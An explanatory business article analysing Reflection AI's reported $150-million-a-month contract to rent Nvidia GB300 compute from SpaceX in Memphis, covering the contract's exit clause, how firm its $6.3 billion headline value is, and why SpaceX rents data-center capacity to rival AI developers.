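# Reflection AI's $6.3 billion computing contract with SpaceX (June 2026)

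## Who are Reflection AI and SpaceX's AI division, and what does renting compute mean?

On 22 June 2026, news outlets reported that Reflection AI had agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month to use Nvidia chips in a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Reflection AI is a New York startup developing AI models that anyone can download and run, and SpaceX is Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. The payments were to start on 1 July 2026 and would total about $6.3 billion by the end of 2029 unless either company used its right to end the contract early, according to Quartz, citing CNBC.

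Both companies started in other businesses. Reflection first made software that reads and writes computer code, and SpaceX has owned AI data centers only since February 2026, when it bought Musk's AI company xAI.

### Chips, training and open weights

Most of the calculation in AI runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform many simple operations at the same time. Engineers first designed them to draw images on screens. AI researchers adopted them because language models require an enormous amount of multiplication and addition. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs that AI developers use. The GB300, which Reflection is renting, is a system from Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation that joins GPUs to a central processor. The central processor is a general-purpose chip that runs ordinary software and supplies the GPUs with data. News reports tend to call the whole system a top-of-the-line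 chip, as OODA Loop's *SpaceX signs computing power deal with open-source AI startup Reflection* does.

To be of much use to an AI developer, a GPU needs storage, electricity, cooling and fast links to thousands of other GPUs. The industry calls this combination "compute". SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, lists processors, networking, storage and power systems under that term in its glossary.

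An AI model consists mainly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. SpaceX expects future versions of its own model, Grok, to approach several trillion parameters. Training uses this hardware to set them. In the first and usually most expensive stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next token of a text (often part of a word). Software compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. Post-training then improves the quality of the answers, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the weights to make success more likely. Inference is the use of the trained model, as when someone types a question and the GPUs compute a reply.

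A large training run uses thousands of closely linked GPUs for weeks or months, while inference continues for as long as the model has users and requires more compute as their number grows. Reflection had not yet released a large model in June 2026, so it needed compute mostly for training and for the experiments that come before it.

After training a model, the developer decides who gets its weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* defines an open-weight model as one that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. (Nvidia has a commercial interest in open weights, since people who run models themselves need GPUs, which Nvidia sells.) Some developers do both. OpenAI, for example, released its first open-weight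 language model since GPT-2 in August 2025 (Goldman, 2025).

Journalists and Reflection's own spokespeople often say "open source" instead, but that term suggests more than Reflection planned to share. According to eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge*, the company intended to release its weights but keep its datasets and training pipelines private, much as Meta had done with its Llama models. Outsiders can run and modify such a model, but they cannot retrain it from scratch the same way.

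### Reflection AI

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in March 2024 to form Reflection AI. Antonoglou had joined DeepMind in 2012, when it was a London startup with about two dozen employees, and had worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and on its successors. Laskin had a doctorate in quantum physics and changed fields after reading the AlphaGo paper. After interviewing in 2021, he joined a new DeepMind team in Toronto. They then worked together on Gemini, Google's family of language models. Antonoglou led the work of adjusting the model towards answers that people prefer, and Laskin led the work on reward models, which score those answers. *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, by Kosner, is the fullest account of this history. It is an admiring account, and Kosner is editorial director at Sequoia Capital, a venture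 capital firm that has backed Reflection since 2024.

The founders also based their business on reinforcement learning. AlphaGo had learned from a clear reward, a game won or lost, and Laskin and Antonoglou thought the same method could make language models dependable at real work, where success is harder to define. When Reflection introduced itself to the public in March 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that its long-term aim was "superintelligence", meaning a system able to do most work that involves a computer, and that its first step was an autonomous programming tool.

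Reflection released its first product, Asimov, in July 2025. Asimov was an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, and it was built to understand large bodies of existing code. Laskin complained that rival coding agents had "amnesia" and lost track of a project between sessions, according to TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on Asimov* (2025). Reflection sold to large companies and let them keep their data on their own systems, a plan that did not require a data center on the scale of Colossus.

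Three months later, the company changed its plans. On 9 October 2025, Reflection announced that it had raised $2 billion and would build "frontier open intelligence accessible to all", in a statement that Dataconomy reproduced. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models at the time. The company presented the change as a natural extension of its work. It said that it had built a system for training large models, that the system had worked on coding, and that it would now apply the same methods to general reasoning.

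Laskin later gave Kosner a more pressing reason. Reflection had been applying its reinforcement learning to open-weight models that other developers had pre-trained. The best of these increasingly came from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, while Meta was turning towards closed models. Reflection expected to sell to governments and regulated businesses, and it could not credibly offer them a product built on a Chinese model. If there was no suitable Western base model, it would have to make one. The two explanations are compatible, although the second was given in hindsight and is also a good sales argument.

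By either account, the change greatly increased the compute that Reflection needed. A company that adapts somebody else's model pays only for post-training. Reflection now planned to pre-train its own model from scratch on tens of trillions of tokens, and to pay for this before it had a model to offer. It was still small, with a staff of 60 in October 2025 according to eWeek, which also reported that it planned to release a frontier language model in 2026.

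Reflection had not yet released a public frontier model by the time of the SpaceX deal, Quartz noted. It was still training its models, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*. Its first public frontier model, Beam, appeared in October 2026, according to Capelouto and Gold's *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (2026).

### How a rocket company came to own AI data centers

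SpaceX was founded in 2002 and until 2026 earned most of its revenue from rocket launches and Starlink, its satellite internet service. The data centers began with xAI, a separate company that Musk started in 2023. xAI launched the first version of Grok that November. To train Grok, it built Colossus in an existing factory building in Memphis. It then built Colossus 2, which has buildings in Memphis and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

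SpaceX says the first group of machines came online in 122 days at Colossus and 91 days at Colossus 2, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on an undeveloped site. The comparison slightly favors SpaceX because it sets the first phase of each project, one of which used an existing building, against the completion of an entirely new facility. Even so, the pace was unusually fast. By June 2026 the two sites together supplied about one gigawatt of computing power, roughly the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor.

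On 2 February 2026 SpaceX announced that it had acquired xAI. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026), and xAI's investors received SpaceX shares in exchange for their own. Musk, who ran both companies, justified the merger by arguing that power plants on Earth cannot meet AI's demand for electricity, but that orbiting data centers in near-constant sunlight could. Fortune (2026) described the idea as unproven and largely theoretical. Granda (2026), in *SpaceX Initiation Report*, an analysis for the data firm PitchBook, pointed to a more immediate benefit: xAI was spending an estimated $1 billion a month, and SpaceX had the earnings to support it. Reflection is renting machines on the ground, and SpaceX expects to launch its first AI satellites in 2028 at the earliest.

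SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time in June 2026, the same month as the Reflection deal. Its stock trades on Nasdaq under the symbol SPCX. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) analysed its first quarterly results as a listed company that August. The listing requires SpaceX to publish accounts and disclose important risks, whereas Reflection, as a private company, publishes only what it chooses to.

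SpaceX's AI division, which came with xAI and has since grown, has gone by several names. In its June 2026 filing, SpaceX called it the "AI segment" and included in it the computing infrastructure, Grok and the social network X, which xAI had bought in March 2025. Press reports from the summer, such as Peers's *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, call it SpaceXAI. By October 2026, SpaceX had renamed the segment "Super Intelligence" in its accounts, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

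### Building a data center or renting one

An AI developer that needs compute can build its own data center or rent space in someone else's. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have long rented out all kinds of computers. More recently they have been joined by neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave whose main cloud business is renting out GPUs for AI. The Verge's *SpaceX made more revenue as an AI company than a space company* pointed out that SpaceX began to compete with them in May and June 2026, when it signed contracts with Anthropic and Google. Unusually for a company that rents out compute, SpaceX also needs the machines for itself. In a prospectus passage highlighted by Willison (2026), it wrote that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while giving outside customers access to part of its capacity.

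Cost is the most obvious reason to rent. SpaceX put $12.7 billion of capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and machines) into its AI segment in 2025, and another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. In the third quarter it spent $16.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). At that rate, the $2 billion that Reflection raised in October 2025 would have lasted about eleven days. Reflection needs far less computing than SpaceX, but Axios estimated that a startup's own data centers would also cost billions, and a builder must find most of that money before any GPUs are running. Rent of $150 million a month, or $1.8 billion a year, is still a lot for a young company, but the payments are spread out and the company can use the machines while it makes them.

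Delay mattered at least as much. If Reflection had broken ground in October 2025 and kept to the two-year benchmark, its data center would have opened in autumn 2027, well after the date it had set for its first frontier model. Reflection, a laboratory of 60 people, did not have the organization to build as fast as xAI did. SpaceX already had GB300s in place, and the contract gave Reflection immediate access to them.

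Renting also changes who bears the risk of a wrong forecast. GPUs lose value as Nvidia releases better ones, and a developer may find after a year that it needs far more or far less compute than it planned. A developer that rents on short notice can leave instead of being left with the hardware. Reflection's contract allows this on 90 days' notice after the first three months.

But SpaceX has the same right, so Reflection could lose its machines while it still needs them, and it will own none of the hardware when the contract ends. Laskin told Kosner that using closed models is like renting from a landlord who can throttle a customer or raise the rent, while using open weights is like buying the house. Reflection itself rents its compute from SpaceX, which trains a competing model at the same site.

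## What did the two companies agree, and how firm is the $6.3 billion?

Neither company has published the contract, so the public knows its terms from Reflection and the press. The Information broke the story, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX lands $6.3bn compute deal with Reflection AI* (2026). CNBC reported the terms from materials it had viewed, and the Wall Street Journal published its own account, which The Verge's *SpaceX’s massive IPO* summarized. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026) attributed the price and dates to Reflection. Reflection also gave them to TechCrunch, according to the news site AI Directory.

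These accounts agree on the main terms, but they are not independent. At least two used information from Reflection, which was seeking new investors at the time and had a reason to publicize a large contract. SpaceX said less, and neither company immediately answered questions for Reuters' *AI startup Reflection signs computing power deal with SpaceX* (2026). Still, the accounts include an exit clause that makes the deal look much less firm, and a startup inflating its news would probably have left that out.

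### The reported terms

Axios reported the monthly fee, the term and the right to leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months, and said that the full fee would follow "an initial ramp period". SpaceX's contract with Anthropic also has a ramp. According to the prospectus passage that Willison quoted, Anthropic pays a reduced fee for two months while SpaceX brings the capacity into service. Reflection's ramp must have been short if the full fee began on 1 July, nine days after the announcement. The companies have not disclosed what, if anything, Reflection paid for those days.

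They have not disclosed the number of GPUs either, so the public terms do not give a price per GPU. Also missing are any service guarantees, prepayment, collateral or fee for leaving early. Each could change the value of the deal considerably:

- Service guarantees matter mostly to Reflection, since a few failed machines can stop a whole training run. Cloud contracts often promise that the machines will work for a minimum share of the time, and give the customer credits when they do not.
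- Prepayment or collateral would protect SpaceX, whose customer had no large model to sell when it signed.
- A fee for leaving early would make the contract firmer than the exit clause suggests.

SpaceX's contract with Google covers about 110,000 GPUs and required SpaceX to deliver them by 30 September 2026, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis of the company's filings by Cape Fear Advisors. If SpaceX missed the date by more than a month, Google could end the contract or take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee. Reflection may have negotiated similar terms, but it had far less bargaining power than Google.

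The difference in disclosure is partly due to timing. SpaceX described the Anthropic and Google contracts in documents for its share sale, when investors needed to know about them. The sale closed on 15 June, and news of the Reflection deal came a week later, when SpaceX no longer had a prospectus to update.

### Where the $6.3 billion comes from

The $6.3 billion headline value is the monthly fee of $150 million multiplied by the full term of 42 months, from July 2026 through December 2029.

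Some coverage gives an end date too early to fit the $6.3 billion total. Curry (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*, cites Bloomberg and says the contract runs until May 2029. That would be 35 months of payments totaling $5.25 billion, and an end in June 2029 would bring the total to $5.4 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's own article, the payments continue "through 2029", and Quartz specifies the end of that year. The most likely explanation is a mix-up with SpaceX's earlier contracts, since Anthropic's ends in May 2029 and Google's in June 2029.

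The $6.3 billion total also depends on the fee staying the same and SpaceX always supplying the full capacity. Most importantly, it depends on neither company ending the contract during the three and a half years when either can do so.

### What the exit clause guarantees

The phrase "after the first three months" is ambiguous, and the difference is worth $450 million.

If it refers to the date on which the contract can end, either company could have given notice on 2 July and left on 30 September. Reflection would have owed three months' fees, or $450 million. If it refers to the date on which either company can first give notice, the earliest notice would have been on 1 October and the earliest exit on 30 December. Reflection would have owed about six months' fees, or $900 million.

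Quartz's wording favors the larger figure, because it describes the right to exit as starting after the three months have passed. Cape Fear Advisors read the similar clause in the Google contract the same way: Google cannot begin to cancel until after 31 December 2026, three months after its full fee starts, so it is bound for about six months. But a journalist's paraphrase cannot settle what the contract means without the clause itself. Either way, the guaranteed part was between 7% and 14% of the $6.3 billion on the day the deal became public.

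The ambiguity has mattered much less since 1 October 2026. On any given day, each company is bound only for the next 90 days, for which Reflection pays about $450 million. In December 2026, for example, they are bound until March 2027. If neither has given notice by then, they will be bound until June.

The clause also weakens the price guarantee that a long contract normally provides. If rents for GB300s fall well below what Reflection pays, Reflection can give notice, or threaten to, and ask for a lower fee. If rents rise, SpaceX can use the same threat to ask for more. The $150 million fee is therefore likely to last only while it stays fairly close to the market price, or while neither side thinks a dispute is worth the trouble.

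SpaceX may also want the machines back for its own work. In a May post on X, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Musk wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for a short term in their contract, and that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back". He was not writing about Reflection, but if SpaceX wanted to be able to reclaim capacity from Anthropic, its largest compute customer, it probably wanted the same from Reflection, a smaller customer whose machines are at the site where SpaceX trains Grok.

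Reflection risks losing its machines in the middle of a training run. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training, so Reflection could resume the run elsewhere without losing all the work. But it would first have to find thousands of linked GPUs, move its data and adapt its software to a new site. Three months might be enough time when GPUs are plentiful, but it might not be when they are scarce, which is when SpaceX would be most likely to give notice.

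Both companies also have a reason to stay, since Reflection would lose time by moving and SpaceX would lose $150 million for every month in which the machines earned nothing. The contract is therefore probably worth more than its legal minimum, but how much more depends on how likely either company is to leave. Even a modest risk of exit quickly reduces the value of a long contract. Suppose, using percentages invented for illustration, that the first six months are certain and that the contract then has a 10% chance of ending in each of the next 12 quarters. The expected total is about $3.8 billion, and the chance of reaching the full $6.3 billion is about 28%. With a 5% chance each quarter, the expected total rises to $4.8 billion and the chance of reaching the full amount to 54%.

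### Headline value and contracted revenue

SpaceX's larger compute contracts also have short notice periods. The table combines the full-term values Quartz reported with Cape Fear Advisors' estimates of the most Anthropic and Google could have to pay if they left as early as possible. The Google fee is from Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026).

| Customer | Monthly fee | Fees over the full term | Fees owed after the earliest possible exit |
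|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | about $45 billion | up to $3.8 billion |
| Google | $920 million | about $30 billion | up to $5.5 billion |
| Reflection | $150 million | $6.3 billion | $450 million or $900 million |
| Total | $2.32 billion | about $81 billion | about $10 billion |

The Next Web, citing Tech Funding News, described the three contracts as more than $80 billion in "committed" revenue. The total is right, but by these estimates the customers had committed to only about an eighth of it.

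SpaceX's own accounts point to a similar conclusion. SpaceX's (2026) second-quarter results list "several" new cloud services agreements with $14.1 billion of contracted sales. News of the Reflection deal came eight days before the quarter ended, so the total should include it, although the results do not break it down by customer. Fortune (2026) called the amount "$14.1 billion in new cloud services agreements", which could suggest it was the contracts' full value.

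According to a note near the end of SpaceX's results, "contracted sales" covers only the period in which a contract is enforceable and neither SpaceX nor the customer can cancel it. It includes revenue that SpaceX has already recorded from the contract. By this definition, most of Reflection's $6.3 billion does not count. The contract would have contributed $450 million or $900 million to the $14.1 billion, depending on what the exit clause means.

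Exit rights therefore account for nearly all of the roughly $67 billion gap between the headline total and the reported $14.1 billion. The reported total is still about $4 billion more than the minimum commitments in the table, so exit rights don't explain the exact number.

Part of the difference may come from the Anthropic contract. According to the prospectus, either party can end it on 90 days' notice, but Musk called it "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". The Primer Desk (2026), an unsigned analysis of SpaceX's quarterly report, dates the contract to 3 May, so 180 days would run to 30 October. Anthropic would owe $5 billion in full monthly fees from July to October. SpaceX also recorded $1.6 billion from its new agreements in the second quarter, presumably most of it from Anthropic. Those two amounts and the Google and Reflection minimums add up to about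 $13 billion. If Anthropic could give notice only after the 180 days, another three months of fees would bring the total to between $16 billion and $17 billion.

The reported $14.1 billion lies between these estimates. Google's reduced fees before October could account for some of the remainder, as could SpaceX's agreements with smaller customers such as Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Without a breakdown by customer, the calculation cannot show which version of the Anthropic terms is correct, but $14.1 billion is about what one would expect if SpaceX counted only a few months of each contract.

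In the same results, SpaceX reported a company-wide backlog, the usual measure of signed work not yet delivered, of $47.5 billion at the end of June. The three compute contracts have a combined headline value of $81 billion, which can exceed the backlog only because most of it is not a firm order.

### The SEC's question about the Anthropic contract

The text of one of these contracts would resolve many of the open questions. On 29 May 2026, while reviewing SpaceX's plan to sell shares, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked whether the company had considered publicly filing its agreement with Anthropic. SpaceX had already revised its description of that deal, including the fee, after an earlier SEC comment.

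The rule they cited, Item 601(b)(10), requires companies to file important contracts publicly with the SEC. It exempts contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless the company depends substantially on them. Cape Fear Advisors argue that SpaceX does depend on its Anthropic contract, because the fees are $15 billion a year and SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion. SpaceX could answer that renting out computers has become part of its ordinary business, and that it doesn't depend substantially on a contract either side can end in 90 days. The second argument would be awkward to make, because the prospectus presented the same contract as running to 2029. The newsletter quotes the staff's question but not SpaceX's reply.

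The case for making SpaceX file the Reflection contract is weaker, because the contract's $1.8 billion a year is just under a tenth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue and a smaller share of the company's revenue since. Publishing the Anthropic agreement would still help explain the Reflection contract, because companies often reuse their standard terms. It might show how SpaceX handles outages, late payment and notice.

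### Has either company given notice?

It is unclear whether either company has given notice or changed the terms since 1 October 2026. A listed company has four business days to report that a material contract has ended or materially changed. But SpaceX could reasonably decide that a contract of Reflection's size is not material, so the lack of a report would be only weak evidence that the contract is unchanged.

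The quarterly results also don't show whether the Reflection contract was continuing or about to end. US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides more than a tenth of its revenue. According to The Primer Desk, SpaceX listed two such customers in the second quarter and named neither. Reflection is well below the threshold. In the third quarter, three payments of $150 million each would have been about 3% of SpaceX's $14.6 billion in revenue and 6% of the AI segment's $7.56 billion. Gerut, reporting those results on 20 October, mentioned leases to Anthropic and Google but not to Reflection, as one would expect in either case.

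In an October article about Reflection's new model, Axios referred to a SpaceX deal signed "in recent weeks", although the June contract was by then more than three months old. Axios may have been using the phrase loosely, or the companies may have signed a second agreement or revised the first. Both companies had just gained the right to leave the June contract, so it would have been a good time to revise it.

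If the June terms still apply and neither company has given notice, the contract will last at least until early March 2027. By then Reflection will have paid SpaceX about $1.2 billion, roughly a fifth of the $6.3 billion.

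## Why does SpaceX rent its computers to rival AI companies?

When Reflection signed, SpaceX had been supplying computers to other AI developers for only about two months. The best-supported explanation for the new business is that SpaceX had built more capacity than revenue from its own AI products could cover, its AI segment was losing billions of dollars, and other developers would pay immediately for working machines. Commentators have also pointed to technical trouble at Colossus 1, the June share sale and how quickly SpaceX can build.

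### The other customers

In the earliest agreement described in its prospectus, from April 2026, SpaceX supplied GPUs to the coding-tool maker Cursor, and the two companies agreed to work together on improving Grok. SpaceX also received an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. If SpaceX had dropped the option, it would have owed Cursor $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and an $8.5 billion fee for services. SpaceX announced the purchase before the end of June and completed it in the third quarter.

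Anthropic's deal came next, in May. Asianet Newsable reported that it covered more than 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, while SpaceX's filing of 1 June gives about 325,000 across both Colossus sites. The larger number probably reflects the expansion that Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data under the contract, an important protection because it runs its software on a competitor's machines.

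Google signed its agreement in early June, a week before SpaceX's shares began trading. Further agreements cover the six months starting in October 2026 and are worth $6.7 billion in total, or about $1.1 billion a month, which is more than Google pays.

| Customer | Agreed | Fee | Period | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | April 2026 | not disclosed | until SpaceX bought the company | not disclosed |
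| Anthropic | May 2026 | $1.25 billion a month | to May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 | about 325,000 |
| Google | June 2026 | $920 million a month | October 2026 to June 2029 | about 110,000 |
| Reflection | June 2026 | $150 million a month | July 2026 to December 2029 | not disclosed |
| Further agreements | 2026 | $6.7 billion in total | six months from October 2026 | not known |

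Reflection is a small customer. Its $150 million a month is about 6% of the $2.32 billion that it, Anthropic and Google have agreed to pay SpaceX each month. Losing that rent would make little difference to SpaceX, which is one reason to doubt that the company would keep machines for Reflection if it needed them elsewhere.

It is unclear whether SpaceX delivered Google's chips by 30 September, the deadline reported by Bloomberg Law. A Reuters report of 20 October, published by KSL as *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, still listed Google among the companies paying for compute. That is weak evidence of on-time delivery, because the contract gave SpaceX another month before Google could terminate it. The contract probably survived, since SpaceX would have had to tell its shareholders promptly if it had lost a deal worth up to $30 billion. A late or partial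 delivery at a lower fee would have been easier to miss.

### Did SpaceX have machines to spare?

SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it had "sufficient capacity" for both Grok and its customers, and that it could take capacity back for its own projects if needed. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) likewise described the business as renting out unused computing capacity.

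The computing capacity that SpaceX rents out is large for a surplus. Asianet Newsable reported that Anthropic's 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 have a power supply of more than 300 megawatts. At the same rate, 325,000 GPUs would need about 440 megawatts, close to a third of the 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity that SpaceX had at the end of June. A company that can rent out this much either built well ahead of its needs or decided that the machines were worth more to someone else.

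SpaceX's accounts suggest that it moved some machines from its own research to customers. Its AI capacity grew by 40% between the first and second quarters of 2026, yet the AI segment's research and development costs, which include the infrastructure used for that research, fell from $2.38 billion to $2.18 billion. The segment's cost of revenue, which covers the expense of serving customers, rose from $456 million to $1.1 billion. These changes would be expected if GPUs used for training Grok, or set aside for it, were switched to serving Anthropic, but the published figures are not detailed enough to prove this.

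Grok's weak position in the market made it easier for SpaceX to rent to rivals. According to the Reuters report, SpaceX's own AI software has been overshadowed by that of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* argues that if Grok were what protected SpaceX from competition, Anthropic would be the last company it rented the servers to. Renting does help SpaceX's rivals, but refusing would have hurt them only while they could not find computers elsewhere. In July, Reuters reported that Meta was in talks to lease Anthropic up to $10 billion of computing power over two years.

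Spare capacity helps explain why SpaceX began renting out its computers, but the company no longer rents out only what it has left over. According to EconoTimes, SpaceX said in the third quarter that additional cloud agreements had increased the capacity it was preparing for outside customers.

### The mixed chips at Colossus 1

A more technical explanation is that SpaceX could not use Colossus 1 properly. The site contains at least three types of Nvidia GPU system: the H100, the H200 (which has more memory), and the newer, much faster GB200. Saleem writes in *SpaceX Locks Google Into A $920 Million-Per-Month Compute Deal After Anthropic* that xAI apparently could not train Grok effectively on this mixture and moved its training to Colossus 2.

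The problem is plausible because faster GPUs in a large training run must wait for slower ones at every step. Software divides each batch of text among thousands of GPUs. Each GPU calculates how the weights should change to improve the predictions on its share, and the GPUs then combine their results before any of them can begin the next batch. Engineers can give the slower chips less work or keep each type for a separate job, but both methods complicate the system and reduce the size or efficiency of a single run. Mixed chips affect inference much less, because an operator can put separate copies of a finished model on separate groups of GPUs, and a slow group does not delay a fast one. A site that is awkward for training Grok could therefore still be very useful to Anthropic, which has many users to serve.

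However, Saleem attributes the story only to "anecdotal chatter". Anthropic has full access to Colossus 1, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, and SpaceX trains Grok 5 at Colossus 2. Both facts fit the story but don't confirm it, because a developer with a new site full of faster chips would probably move its largest training run there even if the old site worked perfectly.

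Trouble at Colossus 1 doesn't explain the Reflection deal either. Reflection rents GB300s, which are among SpaceX's newest machines, at Colossus 2, the site SpaceX prefers for its own training. Anthropic's contract also includes some capacity there. At most, the mix of chips at Colossus 1 explains why SpaceX was willing to rent out nearly all of that data center in May.

### The share sale

SpaceX also needed revenue to show investors. Its AI segment had operating losses of $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first three months of 2026. SpaceX disclosed those losses and the Anthropic contract in its prospectus, published on 20 May. The Deep Dive treated the contract as at least part of how SpaceX would offset the losses. Anthropic's full fee is $3.75 billion a quarter, more than the segment's first-quarter loss. SpaceX already owned many of the machines, so it did not have to spend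 an equal amount to earn that fee.

Saleem wrote that SpaceX was renting out idle machines to improve its prospects in the share sale. Sean Cray, an analyst at the credit rating firm Moody's, took a similar but more favorable view. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rentals give SpaceX immediate revenue from what it has already built and show investors that its AI segment does not have to rely on Grok.

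The timing of the first contracts supports the idea that SpaceX signed them to help sell its shares. It announced the Anthropic and Google deals while it was trying to persuade investors to buy, and together they would bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. But SpaceX kept signing customers after the sale closed, including Reflection, and in July the Wall Street Journal reported that it was discussing data center capacity with the Pentagon. The listing probably made SpaceX hurry and may have affected how prominently it described the contracts, but it does not explain why the business continued afterward.

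### An advantage in building quickly

SpaceX explains the rentals by saying that it builds data centers faster and more cheaply than others. Cray said that demand for compute was growing faster than supply and that SpaceX could charge a premium to companies that needed it immediately. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reported that, on the August earnings call, Musk likened SpaceX's competitors to children playing baseball against professionals and dismissed building data centers as trivial for a company that has made rockets reusable.

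SpaceX's speed was worth a great deal to Reflection, which was in a hurry. It is less clear how long this advantage will last, because it depends on a shortage of computing capacity that SpaceX's competitors are also trying to end. OpenAI and its partners are building a network of data centers called Stargate, and Meta may start renting out computers too. If enough of these projects open, customers will no longer need to pay extra for computers that are ready immediately.

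### What the rents have earned

SpaceX has published two sets of quarterly results since it began renting out compute. The table includes the quarter before for comparison.

| AI segment | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $818 million | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
| of which advertising | $343 million | $367 million | $538 million |
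| of which AI solutions and infrastructure | $475 million | $2.19 billion | $7.02 billion |
| Operating income (loss) | ($2.47 billion) | ($1.26 billion) | $431 million |
| Capital spending | $7.7 billion | $15.8 billion | $16.4 billion |

The revenue category "AI solutions and infrastructure" combines rents with subscriptions to Grok and X and, since the acquisition, sales of Cursor. SpaceX reported that its new cloud services agreements brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves about $600 million for everything else in the category. The whole category brought in $475 million a quarter earlier, before the large contracts began. Subscriptions and other products therefore grew by a little over $100 million, while rents went from almost nothing to more than 60% of the segment's revenue.

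Nearly all of the rent seems to have come from one company. A buyer that SpaceX called "Customer B" provided 19.5% of its total revenue in the second quarter, or about $1.5 billion. The Next Web concluded that Customer B was Anthropic, a guess supported by how close that amount is to the $1.6 billion from cloud agreements.

SpaceX did not provide a similar breakdown for the third quarter. According to EconoTimes, it attributed the growth mainly to cloud agreements, the Cursor acquisition and greater use of Grok. The contracts allow a rough estimate. Three months of full fees would be $3.75 billion from Anthropic and $450 million from Reflection, or $4.2 billion in total. That would leave about $2.8 billion for Cursor, Grok, X subscriptions, smaller cloud customers and any early payments from Google, whose full fee had not yet started. If Grok and X subscriptions earned about what they had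 in the second quarter, a little over $2 billion of this came from Cursor and the other cloud customers, and there is no good way to divide it further.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic and Reflection paid in full and that SpaceX recorded the money in the months when it was due. Even if it is somewhat wrong, it is consistent with the Reuters report that SpaceX makes its AI money mainly by renting out data centers. It also shows that rent accounted for only part of the $5 billion jump in revenue between the two quarters. Some of the rest came from Cursor, which SpaceX had bought.

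Reflection's share of the business looks larger when compared with profit. Its three payments of $150 million slightly exceeded the segment's operating income of $431 million, in the segment's first profitable quarter since the listing. Reflection contributed less than $450 million of profit, because SpaceX has to pay for the electricity and the wear on the machines, but the segment's profit was close enough to zero that even a small customer mattered.

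Depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads a machine's cost over the years its owner expects to use it, is one reason the profit was so thin. It came to $1.9 billion for the AI segment in the second quarter. SpaceX's preferred measure of earnings, adjusted EBITDA, leaves out depreciation. By that measure the segment earned $1.1 billion in the quarter, while its operating loss was $1.26 billion. The operating result is more informative for a company that rents out GPUs, because the machines' loss of value is a real expense.

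### Will the new data centers pay for themselves?

SpaceX's executives say each AI investment pays for itself within a year, according to CNBC reporting that The Next Web cited in August. They did not publish the calculation.

Morningstar's estimate was even more favorable. Using a construction cost that SpaceX had deleted from its prospectus, it calculated that Anthropic's rent would cover twice that cost in 2.2 months. But Anthropic pays $2.75 billion in 2.2 months, or about $8,500 for each of the 325,000 GPUs it uses, and one such GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars. The deleted figure must therefore have covered the buildings and their equipment but not the chips, which cost more and lose value fastest.

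A cruder but more complete test compares the rent with SpaceX's capital spending on AI. According to its accounts, SpaceX put about $52.7 billion of capital spending into its AI segment from January 2025 through September 2026. Anthropic, Google and Reflection have agreed to pay a combined $27.8 billion a year. The six-month agreements would add $13.4 billion if they continued at the same rate for a full year. At the resulting total of about $41 billion a year, the rent would equal the capital spending in a little over 15 months, excluding the costs of electricity, staff and interest.

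The comparison is somewhat unfair to SpaceX because some of the $52.7 billion bought machines for Grok or capacity that is still under construction. However, it also leaves out what xAI spent on Colossus 1 before 2025, which makes SpaceX's position look better. A payback of about a year looks optimistic for the whole business, but it is not absurd for a new group of machines that a customer rents in full from the first day.

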